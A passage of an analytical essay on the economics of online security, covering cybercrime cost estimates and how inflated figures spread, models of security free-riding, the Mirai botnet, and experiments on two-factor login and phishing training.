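Tax and welfare fraud, old crimes that now happen online, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment card fraud and similar offences cost a few tens of dollars. New crimes such as fake antivirus software bring in perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen altogether, but the indirect and defence costs are at least ten times that. The study gives the example of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing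 spam.

Anderson and colleagues give no grand total because they expect people would quote it without the caveats. But adding up their worldwide figures shows where the ratio comes from. Criminals take about $2.5 billion a year from the new crimes. Antivirus software, patching, policing and the defences of banks and other companies cost about $16 billion, or six times as much. The ratio reaches ten only if we add a further $10 billion for cleaning up infected computers, which is an indirect loss under the study's own definitions.

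These inputs are rough. The clean-up figure starts from a 2007 consumer survey that Anderson and colleagues consider highly questionable. They also admit that another $10 billion, for companies' general defences, is a guess.

Six of the eight authors took part in a follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), which found much the same pattern, with new computer crimes costing tens of cents per citizen and defence tens of dollars. One of the six, Clayton (2019), gave a more extreme comparison in a talk, *Plus Ça Change*, putting the new crimes at 10 cents a head and defence at about $100, roughly a thousand times as much.

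The ratio depends heavily on which crimes are counted. The defences in the follow-up also protect against payment fraud, which costs tens of dollars a head, and they no longer look extravagant compared with that larger sum. A high ratio wouldn't prove waste, because the defences reduce what criminals earn. The authors argue for spending less on prevention and more on arrests, partly because evidence suggests that a few gangs commit much of the crime, so catching them would spare everyone else some of the expense.

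The study supports Herley less than it first seems to. Its definition of defence costs includes inconvenience, but its table has no line for the time people spend on passwords, links and warnings. Nearly all the defence costs it counts are financial, and companies pay most of them.

### Where the trillions came from

In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion in the previous year to data theft and cybercrime. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) traced the figure for the news organisation ProPublica. McAfee had paid for a survey of about 1,000 technology executives, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the responses. The surveyed firms had lost an average of $4.6 million in intellectual property. A group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales officials multiplied that average by the number of similar companies in the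 countries studied. A total of $1 trillion would require roughly 217,000 companies with the same average loss.

The trillion-dollar figure appeared only in McAfee's press release. Eugene Spafford, who led the work at Purdue, said he was appalled when he saw it in the news, and a colleague said she had objected to it before publication. Four months later, President Obama used it in his first major speech on cybersecurity, and the official review he was presenting cited the press release for the figure. In 2012, Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency, repeated it while urging Congress to pass cybersecurity legislation. So did the main sponsors of that year's Cybersecurity Act, a failed bill that would have created voluntary standards for operators of critical infrastructure.

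Alexander also said that American companies lost $250 billion a year to theft of intellectual property, citing the security firm Symantec. Symantec had taken the number from elsewhere, with a faulty footnote. Maass and Rajagopalan traced it to the FBI, which said it had not developed the figure. They then followed it through the Justice Department and the US Trade Representative to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

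McAfee later paid a Washington think tank for a new study, which estimated that cybercrime cost the United States $100 billion a year. McAfee (2013) presented this figure as an advance on "years of guesswork". The company's worldwide estimate fell from $1 trillion to $300 billion. Morgan (2020), in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, argued that the original estimate had been right.

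Morgan edits the magazine of Cybersecurity Ventures, the research firm behind the even larger figure of $10.5 trillion for 2025. The firm had forecast losses of $6 trillion for 2021 and assumed they would grow 15% a year, which gives $10.5 trillion by 2025. The 2025 figure is therefore no better than the 2021 one, which CISA found hard to reconcile with almost any other worldwide estimate. Losses of $10.5 trillion would equal nearly a tenth of the world's annual output.

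CISA wanted a figure that could guide federal spending. The estimates it collected for the United States ranged from under $1 billion to $242 billion a year, with outliers in the trillions. It concluded that none could serve as a baseline for weighing costs against benefits. It also noted that security vendors use national totals to urge spending, often without evidence that their products would reduce the losses.

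### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A figure can also mislead when researchers count real incidents but classify them badly. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2,800 attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attributed 80.83% of them to groups or methods that used AI. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

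The trade press repeated the number. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said it was based on comprehensive real-world data. The security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins then criticized the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, they objected that there was no evidence AI was involved. MIT took the paper down and promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

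Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont, who says the firms that clean up after attacks were finding that intruders mostly got in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody had updated. The study's withdrawal shows only that it failed to measure criminals' use of AI in 2025, not that they weren't using it. But a reader who believed the 80% figure might have bought new defences against AI when spending the money on updates would have done more good.

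### What official counts miss

Many victims never tell anyone. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) says that Australians reported losing over A$634 million to scams in 2019, and that this figure is probably too low. Companies may keep quiet for fear of losing customers, and some don't know that anyone has copied their data. CISA found no sound way to estimate what share of incidents goes unreported.

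A major advantage of official counts over surveys is that they are not extrapolated from a sample, so a false complaint of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the FBI's total. The $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing in 2025 is therefore likely to be less than they actually lost, even if some complaints are exaggerated. Estimates that add unreported losses rely on extrapolation again, so they can magnify errors as surveys do.

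Surveys are also more reliable when they ask whether something happened than when they ask how much it cost. In a survey of 1,000 people, one false "yes" raises the victimisation rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. That is still too much error for measuring phishing, which has a rate of 0.37%, but it hardly matters for common crimes. Clayton cites survey estimates that 10% of Americans suffered an unauthorised debit in 2016 and that British residents suffered 3.5 million frauds in a year. Based on such surveys, the 2019 follow-up concluded that about half of all property crime had moved online.

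Reported losses have risen steeply. CISA's review gives the FBI's total for 2019 as $3.5 billion, a sixth of the 2025 figure. Some of the increase may come from victims becoming more willing to report, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

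Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though nobody has established how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

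None of these reports gives a victimisation rate or total losses, and more attacks don't always mean more stolen money. Herley and Florêncio compare phishers to fishermen in a sea that anyone may fish. People keep joining as long as the work pays better than other jobs, until they deplete the stock and the total catch falls. On this theory, a tool that makes phishing easier can increase the number of attacks but reduce the total amount stolen. That happens only if phishers have already overfished, however, and AI may let attackers reach victims who weren't profitable to attack before.

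If the victimisation rate does rise, every precaution that works against these attacks becomes more valuable but takes no more effort. If phishing claimed eight times as many victims as in Herley's calculation, with the same harm to each, reading links for a minute a day would still take over 12 times as long as it could save. But at that rate, a precaution that took ten minutes to set up and no effort afterwards would save those ten minutes within a year if it stopped about a third of the thefts. On Herley's original figures, it would need nearly three years, even if it stopped every theft.

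The autumn reports are mainly about attacks on organisations, so they strengthen the case for company-wide precautions, such as installing updates promptly, more than the case for asking customers to choose longer passwords.

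## When sensible individual neglect makes everyone less secure

A precaution may not be worth one person's time, yet everyone may be worse off if nobody takes it. Suppose a woman never changes the factory password on her security camera, and a criminal uses the camera to help take a stranger's website offline. She has saved ten minutes, and the stranger bears the loss. In economists' models of choices like hers, the harm that individual neglect does to the group depends on how one person's care changes other people's risk.

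### Who free-rides

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats a computer system's reliability as a public good, meaning that everyone who uses the system benefits whether or not they helped to secure it. Each person's expected payoff is

P(F) × v − c × x

where x is her effort, c is what each unit of effort costs her, v is what a working system is worth to her, and P(F) is the chance that the system works. F is the rule that combines everyone's efforts. Varian compares three such rules, using the example of a city wall.

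Under "total effort", the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. The person who gains most relative to her cost builds until another hour is no longer worth it to her. Everyone else free-rides, because another hour is worth even less to them relative to its cost. The wall ends up too weak because the builder ignores what her work is worth to her neighbours. If another hour costs $10 and is worth $3 to each of ten people, nobody works it, although it is worth $30 to the group. The wrong person may also do the work, because the one who cares most isn't always the one who can do it most cheaply.

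In the "weakest link" case, attackers come over the lowest stretch of the wall. Nobody can free-ride, because a neighbour's higher stretch doesn't make up for a low one, and building above the lowest point is wasted effort. Security can't rise above the level that suits the person for whom effort is least worthwhile, and it can settle lower if people expect each other to slack. But if everyone is identical and they settle on the best of the possible outcomes, private choice produces the ideal amount of effort, however many people there are.

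In the "best shot" case, there are several walls and security depends only on the highest. One person builds and the rest free-ride, which leaves the same shortfall in security as in the total effort case.

A customer's bank password fits none of these rules well, since a thief who guesses it mainly harms her and her bank. An office network fits the weakest-link rule better, because an intruder who gets in with one employee's password can often reach the rest of the network.

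### Two firms on one network

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) show how neglect can spread even among people who would all gain from taking care. Their main example is a pair of airlines that can screen their own luggage but not the bags they receive from each other. The same figures apply to two firms on a shared network.

Suppose two neighbouring firms each have, if unprotected, a 20% chance of causing themselves a $1,000 loss and a 10% chance of causing the other firm the same loss. Protection costs $185 and removes a firm's own 20% risk, but not the risk from its neighbour. Each firm can suffer the loss only once. The table gives each firm's expected cost.

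| | Second firm protects | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm protects** | $185 each | First $285, second $200 |
| **First firm does not** | First $200, second $285 | $280 each |

A firm should buy protection only if its neighbour does. If the neighbour is protected, the firm pays $185 with protection and $200 without it. If not, the firm pays $285 with protection and $280 without it. Protection is worth less beside an unprotected neighbour because, in a tenth of the cases where it stops the firm from causing its own loss, the neighbour causes the loss anyway. This lowers its value from $200 to $180, just under its $185 price.

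Economists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. There are two here, one in which both firms protect and one in which neither does. The second costs each firm $95 more, but a fine of slightly over $5 for going unprotected would be enough to move them to the first. If protection cost between $200 and $280, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by neglecting security whatever the other does, although both would gain if both protected.

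The problem gets worse as the network grows, because every unprotected computer can infect all the others. With the same probabilities, protecting a computer is worth $180 if one other computer is unprotected, about $77 if nine are, and little more than $1 if 49 are. For airlines, the value of protection stays at about $181 however many airlines there are, because a bomb can explode only once.

The computer version assumes that a protected machine has no defence against others on its own network. This is fair for an office where machines trust each other, but it exaggerates the danger to a home computer that treats all incoming traffic as untrusted. In other cases, other people's precautions reduce the incentive to take one's own. Kunreuther and Heal note that a person has less reason to get vaccinated when everyone else already has been.

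### Backups, decoys and users who count only their own losses

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, add a choice that Varian left out. Their users can pay for protection, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, or for "self-insurance" such as backups, which makes a successful attack less costly. A user's expected loss is

p × L × (1 − s) × (1 − H)

where p is the chance of an attack, L is the loss, s is the share of it that backups save, and H is the protection that everyone's choices produce together.

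Suppose 20 users each face an expected loss of $100, and full protection costs $10 each. If everyone buys it, each user is $90 better off. But when protection depends on the group's total effort, one user's $10 raises everyone's protection by only a twentieth, which saves her $5. So nobody buys it, and if backups cost less than $100, everyone buys those instead.

In the weakest-link game, protection can be an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If each user has a 1% chance of slipping, the chance that at least one does is about 10% among ten users and over 99% among 500. Anyone who expects a slip is better off making backups. That is sensible for the user, but backups don't protect other people from attacks by her infected computer.

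In the best-shot game, Grossklags and colleagues find no equilibrium in which anyone protects, reasoning that identical users who act simultaneously will keep switching between protecting and free-riding. Varian's result, in which one user protects and the others free-ride, is more convincing because no user then gains by changing, although deciding who goes first is difficult.

They also introduce a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected machine. Each user tries to be slightly better protected than the weakest, and together they spend more on security than is good for the group. Someone planning for the whole group would leave one machine exposed as a decoy and have everyone else do the bare minimum. This supports Herley's view that more effort isn't always better. But the game includes only its players' losses, so it understates the harm of leaving a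 machine exposed if criminals use it against outsiders.

Real users may not think about their neighbours. Grossklags and Johnson (2009), in *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, model a network of "naïve" users who consider only the direct threat to themselves. Such a user acts when her machine becomes unusable, but not when it quietly relays spam to other people. The network also includes one expert, who understands that a single unprotected machine exposes everyone.

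Suppose the loss is $1,000 and protection costs $50, less than insurance. A naïve user protects her machine if her own chance of attack is at least 5%. The model spreads these chances evenly between 0 and 100%, so 95% of naïve users protect. Yet the chance that all of them do is only 36% with 20 naïve users and 0.6% with 100. In the larger network, protection is therefore worth at most $6 to the expert, so she doesn't buy it either, and an observer couldn't tell her from a careless user. The even spread of attack chances makes the mathematics manageable, but it is optimistic, because fewer users will protect their machines if most face a much smaller threat.

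None of these models is evidence of how people actually behave. Grossklags and colleagues were planning laboratory experiments, and their early trials suggested that players often try different strategies to learn how the game works.

### What Herley's totals leave out

Herley adds up effort and losses across all users, so his claim applies to society as well as the individual, and in principle it includes harm that users do to each other.

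But Herley's table of the costs of online fraud covers only attackers, banks, victims and other users. It leaves out outsiders, such as a shop whose website fails under traffic from hijacked home computers, or the company that carries the traffic. The omission hardly matters for advice about bank passwords. It matters more for advice that keeps criminals from taking over a machine, and it would also matter more for altered AI models. To cover such cases, the harm in his inequality would have to include losses to outsiders.

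Kunreuther and Heal's model also weakens Herley's argument that users ignore security advice because they have found the effort too great for the benefit. In the two-firm example, both firms can neglect a precaution that would leave each of them $95 better off if both took it. Widespread neglect is therefore weak evidence that a precaution isn't worthwhile for society as a whole.

### The Mirai botnet

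Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, shows how large the harm to outsiders can be. It consisted mainly of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracks it over seven months.

Each device infected with Mirai sent probes to random internet addresses. When another device answered, the malware tried ten logins from a list of 62, mostly factory defaults with passwords such as "admin" and "123456". If one worked, a separate program installed Mirai, and the new device began sending probes too. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and soon held between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers.

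Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks, but their count began after two of the most famous. One hit the French hosting company OVH, which reported traffic of more than a terabit per second. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, this was the largest attack on public record at the time. The other took the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days.

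Krebs later examined who bore the cost of the attack on him. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the attacker rented 24,000 devices for a few hundred dollars. Akamai had been protecting the site for free but dropped it because the traffic was hurting paying customers. It later estimated that continuing would have cost millions. Researchers at Berkeley estimated that the attack cost the devices' owners $323,973.75, or about $13.50 each.

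Krebs suspects that even $13.50 is too high. The devices the researchers infected in a laboratory used hardly any extra electricity, so most of the estimate is for bandwidth, which may never appear on an owner's bill. If it doesn't, even an owner who understood this would have had no financial reason to change her password.

The calculation is different for society as a whole. If the owners of all 600,000 devices infected at the peak had each spent ten minutes choosing a new password, their time would have been worth $1.45 million at the $14.50 an hour that Herley uses. That is about $95 for each attack that Antonakakis and colleagues counted, and an attack that takes a business offline could easily cost more. But nobody could have known in advance which devices Mirai would find. If 100 times as many owners had needed to change their passwords, the break-even point would have risen to about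 $9,500 an attack, and many of the targets were game servers. A new password also would not have fixed the router flaw. So the advice would probably have been worthwhile for owners of devices known to be vulnerable, but it is much less clear that it was worth giving to everyone with a camera.

These sums are rough because they rest on so few measurements. The Berkeley study estimated costs to the owners, not to outsiders. Akamai's "millions" is one company's estimate for one customer. Antonakakis and colleagues counted infections and attacks but not losses.

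Some of the better evidence comes from outside computing. In an earlier version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars, which found that its benefits to society greatly exceeded those to the buyer. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it can deter them from stealing any car. An attacker stopped by a good password, however, knows at once and tries the next machine, so there is little reason to expect the password to benefit other users in the same way.

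### Attention as a common pasture

Herley can answer that security advice creates a spillover of its own. He compares user attention to an overgrazed pasture, because everyone who writes a rule uses some of it. Suppose a woman is willing to spend five minutes a day on security, and 20 organisations each ask her for one minute. Each organisation gains if she follows its rule, but doing so takes her time and leaves less for the other 19. If a bank adds a password rule, she may put off the update that would have kept her router out of a botnet. The bank has no more reason to consider that harm than a camera owner has to consider the harm to the stranger.

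This is an externality, and it limits how much effort Mirai can justify asking of users. Ten minutes spent securing a camera may save a stranger money, but the gain is smaller if the user would otherwise have spent that time on something more useful. Herley adds that exaggerating one danger takes attention away from the others.

The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because users' attention recovers by the next day, and users can and do refuse demands on it. Herley also assumes that users have a fixed amount of attention and doesn't measure how much of it one new rule takes from another. Still, anyone who wants to ask more of users to protect outsiders has to consider the attention this would take from other rules.

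### Protection that users don't have to think about

One way to avoid both problems is to have someone other than the user do the work. Varian shows that when security depends on total effort, a fine or legal liability should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. He warns that this holds only in special circumstances, but Mirai comes close to them because the force of an attack depends on how many devices the attacker controls. The manufacturer can change a factory setting once, instead of hundreds of thousands of owners each having to change it at home.

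Lawsuits are a clumsy way to achieve this. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 and where it came from. Tracing an attack to the makers of 24,000 devices would not be much easier. Kunreuther and Heal see a stronger case for regulation when everyone would gain from a precaution but nobody wants to be the first to take it.

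Automatic updates take almost no attention, but a faulty one can disable many devices at once, and updates stop when the maker loses interest in a product. The closest thing to a test in Mirai's history came after the botnet's peak, when Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Infections then fell, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the patch is the most likely explanation.

They also compared networks between September 2016 and February 2017. Infections fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, 90.2% at Vietnam's VNPT and 80.2% at Claro. These three networks accounted for about 30% of the total decline. This suggests that some operators had taken action, since it is unlikely that so many owners on the same few networks all changed their passwords at about the same time. But the study had no comparison group, and they identified infected devices by a quirk in Mirai's scanning. Any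 devices taken over by rival malware without that quirk would have disappeared from the count while still under criminal control.

Since April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has banned companies from selling consumer devices with a universal default password. Each device must have its own password or make the buyer set one. Manufacturers must also state how long they will provide security updates, but the law doesn't require updates to install automatically.

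The law should stop the simplest version of Mirai's attack on new devices, but its effect on botnets is hard to establish. It doesn't cover devices people already own, and it applies only to sales in Britain, which was not among the ten countries with the most infections in September 2016. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections, and their residents benefit only if manufacturers make the same change for every market.

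Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, reported in *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) that the old method still works largely unchanged against routers, video recorders and cameras, and that the number of targets has grown. This doesn't prove that the British law has failed, because there might have been even more targets without it. A fairer test would compare infection rates among devices sold in Britain shortly before and shortly after the rule took effect.

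## Experiments on whether users weigh costs and whether advice protects them

Experiments can test whether people take more care when the danger is greater, which neither Herley's calculation nor the game models can do. Other experiments test whether training and advice reduce the harm. This matters just as much for Herley's claim, because users lose little by rejecting advice that doesn't work.

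### Real money and stated risks

For *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson built a website that worked like an online bank and put real money in its accounts. They recruited 150 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Of these, 125 finished the first five-day round and 107 finished a second. Participants could take home up to $5 a round.

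The site showed each participant the chance that her account would be hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. It then offered her two-factor login by text message, which it said would stop either 50% or 90% of hacks. Participants knew there were no hackers. A program picked the victims at random and emptied their accounts.

Redmiles and colleagues counted a choice as optimal if it left the participant better off on average, valuing her time at $4.97 an hour. By this standard, 48% of participants chose optimally in the first round and 58% in the second. Neither figure is impressive, since tossing a coin would give the optimal choice about half the time. Comparing participants who faced different risks is more useful. The table gives the two extremes, and its last column follows from the shares who chose optimally.

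| Setting | Average saving from two-factor login | Better choice | Chose it, round one / two | Turned on two-factor login, round one / two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, 50% protection | 2.5 cents | Decline | 33% / 46% | 67% / 54% |
| 50% risk, 90% protection | $2.25 | Accept | 63% / 75% | 63% / 75% |

Based on figures given later in the paper, signing up for two-factor login and logging in five times cost about 26 cents, more than the expected saving at the lowest risk. The paper's formula counts the risk only once, although the program that picked victims ran every evening. If the 1% risk applied on all five evenings, the saving would rise to about 12 cents, still less than the cost. Two-thirds of the people in this setting therefore seem to have used two-factor login even though it cost more than it saved.

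The first-round figure for over-protection may be wrong, because it fits badly with the rest of the paper. It would mean that people took as much care against a 1% risk as against a 50% one, but when Redmiles and colleagues statistically modelled who turned on two-factor login, they found that a higher stated risk made people more likely to do so. Also, only 51% of all participants accepted two-factor login in the first round. If the groups were about equal in size, acceptance in the settings between the two extremes must have been only about 37%, which would be strange.

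The second-round figures are easier to believe. Acceptance was 54% at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest, so people did respond to the danger, but weakly, given that two-factor login saved 90 times as much at the highest risk. Declining at the highest risk gave up about $2, while accepting at the lowest wasted about 24 cents' worth of time, and many people wouldn't do a calculation to save that little.

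### Habit and money already in hand

Redmiles and colleagues assigned new risks in the second round, but people tended to repeat their first choice. The odds of accepting were 83 times as high for those who had accepted in the first round. The first choice alone explained about 35% of the variation in second-round decisions. Adding how long people had taken to sign up and log in raised this to 52%, and adding the new risks and settings raised it to 61%.

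The paper attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first decision, but steady preferences would produce the same pattern. Someone who dislikes giving out her phone number has the same reason to decline both times, and the formula for an optimal choice leaves out that dislike. People who had been slow to log in were slightly less likely to accept in the second round, which suggests they had noticed how long logging in took.

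The experiment also tested the endowment effect, in which people value something more because they already have it. Some participants started with $5 and lost it if they failed to log in every day. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar at each daily login. In the first round, the odds of turning on two-factor login were 2.3 times as high among those who started with $5. Part of this gap may be rational, because participants who were still earning had less in their accounts for a hacker to take, whereas the formula uses $5 as the amount at stake for everyone.

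Participants with strong passwords were no more likely to turn on two-factor login than those with weak ones. General interest in security poorly predicted whether people took a particular precaution offered at a stated price.

### Protecting everyone or only those at risk

Redmiles and colleagues then worked out what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered two-factor login to its workers. They assumed that a quarter of workers had weak passwords and a 20% chance of being hacked in a year, that the rest had a 1% chance, and that two-factor login would stop half of all hacks. Each worker stood to lose a week's earnings if hacked.

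If everyone used two-factor login, 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to prevent $148 in losses, for a net loss of $126 after rounding. If only those with something to gain used it, they would spend $32 worth of time to prevent $128 in losses, for a net gain of $96. Nearly all the benefit comes from the quarter of workers with weak passwords.

The $126 is too high because the calculation counts each worker's sign-up cost every week, although she would sign up only once. Removing this cost roughly halves the loss, to about $63. The larger weakness is that the authors chose the 1% and 20% risks arbitrarily, as they acknowledge. The calculation also assumes that finding out which workers are at risk costs nothing.

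Still, the exercise illustrates the problem with Herley's use of averages. Of two workers who log in daily, one with $741 in her account should accept two-factor login once her risk reaches 4.9% a year, while one with $52 should accept it only at 68%.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

In the bank experiment, people could spend time to be safer. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, instead offered people money to take a security risk. In September 2010 they posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to download a program and run it for an hour, without explaining what it did. They raised the payment each week, from one cent to a dollar.

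When the payment was one cent, 22% of the people who viewed the task ran the program. The share stayed about the same at five and ten cents, then rose to 36% at 50 cents and 43% at a dollar. About 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards said they knew that running unknown programs was dangerous.

Half the downloaded copies needed full control of the computer, so newer versions of Windows displayed a warning and asked for permission. The warning made no measurable difference. People saw it after they had already decided what they wanted to do, as happens with an AI agent's request for approval. Some may also have switched such warnings off.

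These results support Herley in one respect, since people gave up safety worth very little in exchange for a very small payment. But it is hard to call their behaviour reckless. The program was harmless, the task came with a consent form for a research study, and workers on online forums had judged it legitimate. Their reasons were weak (one was that antivirus software hadn't flagged it), but those who guessed that the task was safe were right. Because the task posed no real danger, the experiment can't measure how much danger people would accept for a dollar.

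The effect of price is also less certain than it looks, because Christin and colleagues raised the payment over time instead of assigning amounts at random. The task's growing reputation may have attracted some of the later participants. Higher pay also brought in different people. Those offered at least 50 cents rated such programs as more dangerous than those offered less, and were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. Christin and colleagues conclude that more money tempted people who understood the risk.

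They also point out that a worker who lets in a malicious program puts other people at risk, as the owners of hijacked cameras did in the Mirai botnet.

### Rational or boundedly rational

Many participants in the bank experiment did not make fully rational choices, which would have meant accepting two-factor login whenever it saved more than it cost and declining it whenever it cost more. But participants overall accepted it more often as the stated risk rose, which suggests that at least some of them cared about security.

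Redmiles and colleagues describe their participants as boundedly rational, meaning they weighed only some of the relevant facts and relied on habit for the rest. Christin and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people took the money. A dollar now feels more important than a possible infection later, and an easy task looks attractive compared with duller ones that pay about the same. Some people may also have trusted their antivirus software too much.

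"Boundedly rational" describes the results better than "rational" does, but almost any behaviour between perfect calculation and complete indifference fits the term. The idea becomes useful when it predicts particular mistakes. If anchoring is real, for example, users who are asked about two-factor login when their account is nearly empty may refuse, and stick with that choice long after the account has filled up.

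Participants tended to err by accepting the precaution, which is awkward for Herley's explanation. If users reject precautions because the cost is too high, participants facing a 1% risk of losing $5 should have refused, but more than half of them accepted in both rounds. People may follow one clearly explained precaution but ignore the 51st tip on a list. The participants may also have thought that the researchers wanted them to accept.

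The bank experiment shows what people do when they are told their exact risk, such as 1%, and have only $5 to lose. In ordinary life, nobody tells users this, and their savings may be at stake. The experiment can't show whether people estimate real risks correctly, or whether they would think harder if they had more to lose.

### Phishing training in a hospital

Most large employers send their staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks on the link gets a lesson. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups. Four groups each got a different kind of lesson when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page.

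Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. On average, the share of people who clicked was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more, since under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password but 31% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all staff clicked at least once.

A 1.7-point reduction may be worth very little to an employer. Suppose 14% of untrained staff click on a fake email, roughly the average across the ten messages. In a company of 1,000 people, training would reduce clicks from about 140 to 123. An attacker who needs only one stolen password to get into the network would be almost as likely to succeed.

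More than half of all visits to the training pages ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson, which asked them questions, later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received one but didn't finish it. The hospital assigned lessons at random, but people chose whether to finish them, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

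The hospital also required a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This is weaker evidence than the trial because there was no untrained group, so the result could mean either that the course had a lasting benefit or that it had none.

Ho and colleagues consider the time and effort spent on training considerable but don't quantify it. The trial allows a rough estimate of the time. The four trained groups clicked 15,332 times, or about once per person, so the average employee saw one lesson in eight months and probably spent well under a minute on it. On Herley's figures, phishing takes 2.22 minutes a year from the average user, so cutting that by 9.5% would save 13 seconds. Even a glance at the lesson could take that long, and employees also spend time on the fake emails and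 the yearly course. But a stolen password can harm a hospital far more than it harms its owner, who spends 10 hours clearing up. Whether training is worthwhile depends on the employer's losses, which the trial didn't measure.

### When training backfires

In an earlier trial, training seemed to make people more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight fake phishing emails. Half saw a training page if they fell for one. The trained half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The trained half also did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often.

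Lain and colleagues suspect the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The explanation is plausible, but only 151 people completed the survey, and not all of them remembered the page.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024) later ran a six-week trial with 4,554 employees to find out which part of training mattered. Among people who failed at least one of three tests, 7.9% of those who got no response failed all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page and 1.5% of those who got only an email saying they had failed and would have to take training if they failed again. The difference between the page and the email was too small to be meaningful, and people who got the email clicked on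 fewer links.

Lain and colleagues conclude that training works as a reminder and that the lesson itself adds nothing. But the reminder was also a threat, and it went to the employee's manager too, so some people may have become more careful because their boss was watching. Six weeks is too short to show whether either effect lasts.

Two non-randomised studies suggest opposite effects of training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) reports that successful attacks on more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations halved within six months of continuous training. That fall is hard to interpret because later emails may have been easier to spot. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 19,341 university employees to estimate that clicking on a fake email, and so seeing a lesson, raised the chance of clicking on the next one by between 1.4 and 7.1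 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the records can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking.

The randomised trials deserve the most weight. They don't settle whether an ordinary training page helps slightly or does harm, but they give no reason to expect a large benefit. An employee who closes the page after a few seconds probably loses little.

### Warnings and reports

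Some protections that ask less of employees worked much better. Lain and colleagues also put a short warning at the top of some of the fake emails. The group that saw it clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in a group of about the same size that saw no warning. A longer warning that explained what was suspicious did not work meaningfully better than the short one.

The experiment tested the warning under ideal conditions, because the company added it only to fake phishing emails and so it never gave a false alarm. A real filter would also flag some legitimate messages, and people might learn to ignore its warnings, as they may have done with the certificate warnings that Herley criticised.

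The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. After software sorted the reports, technical staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. Reporting resembles the "best shot" case in Varian's model, because one quick report can protect everyone else.

### Recommended habits on real computers

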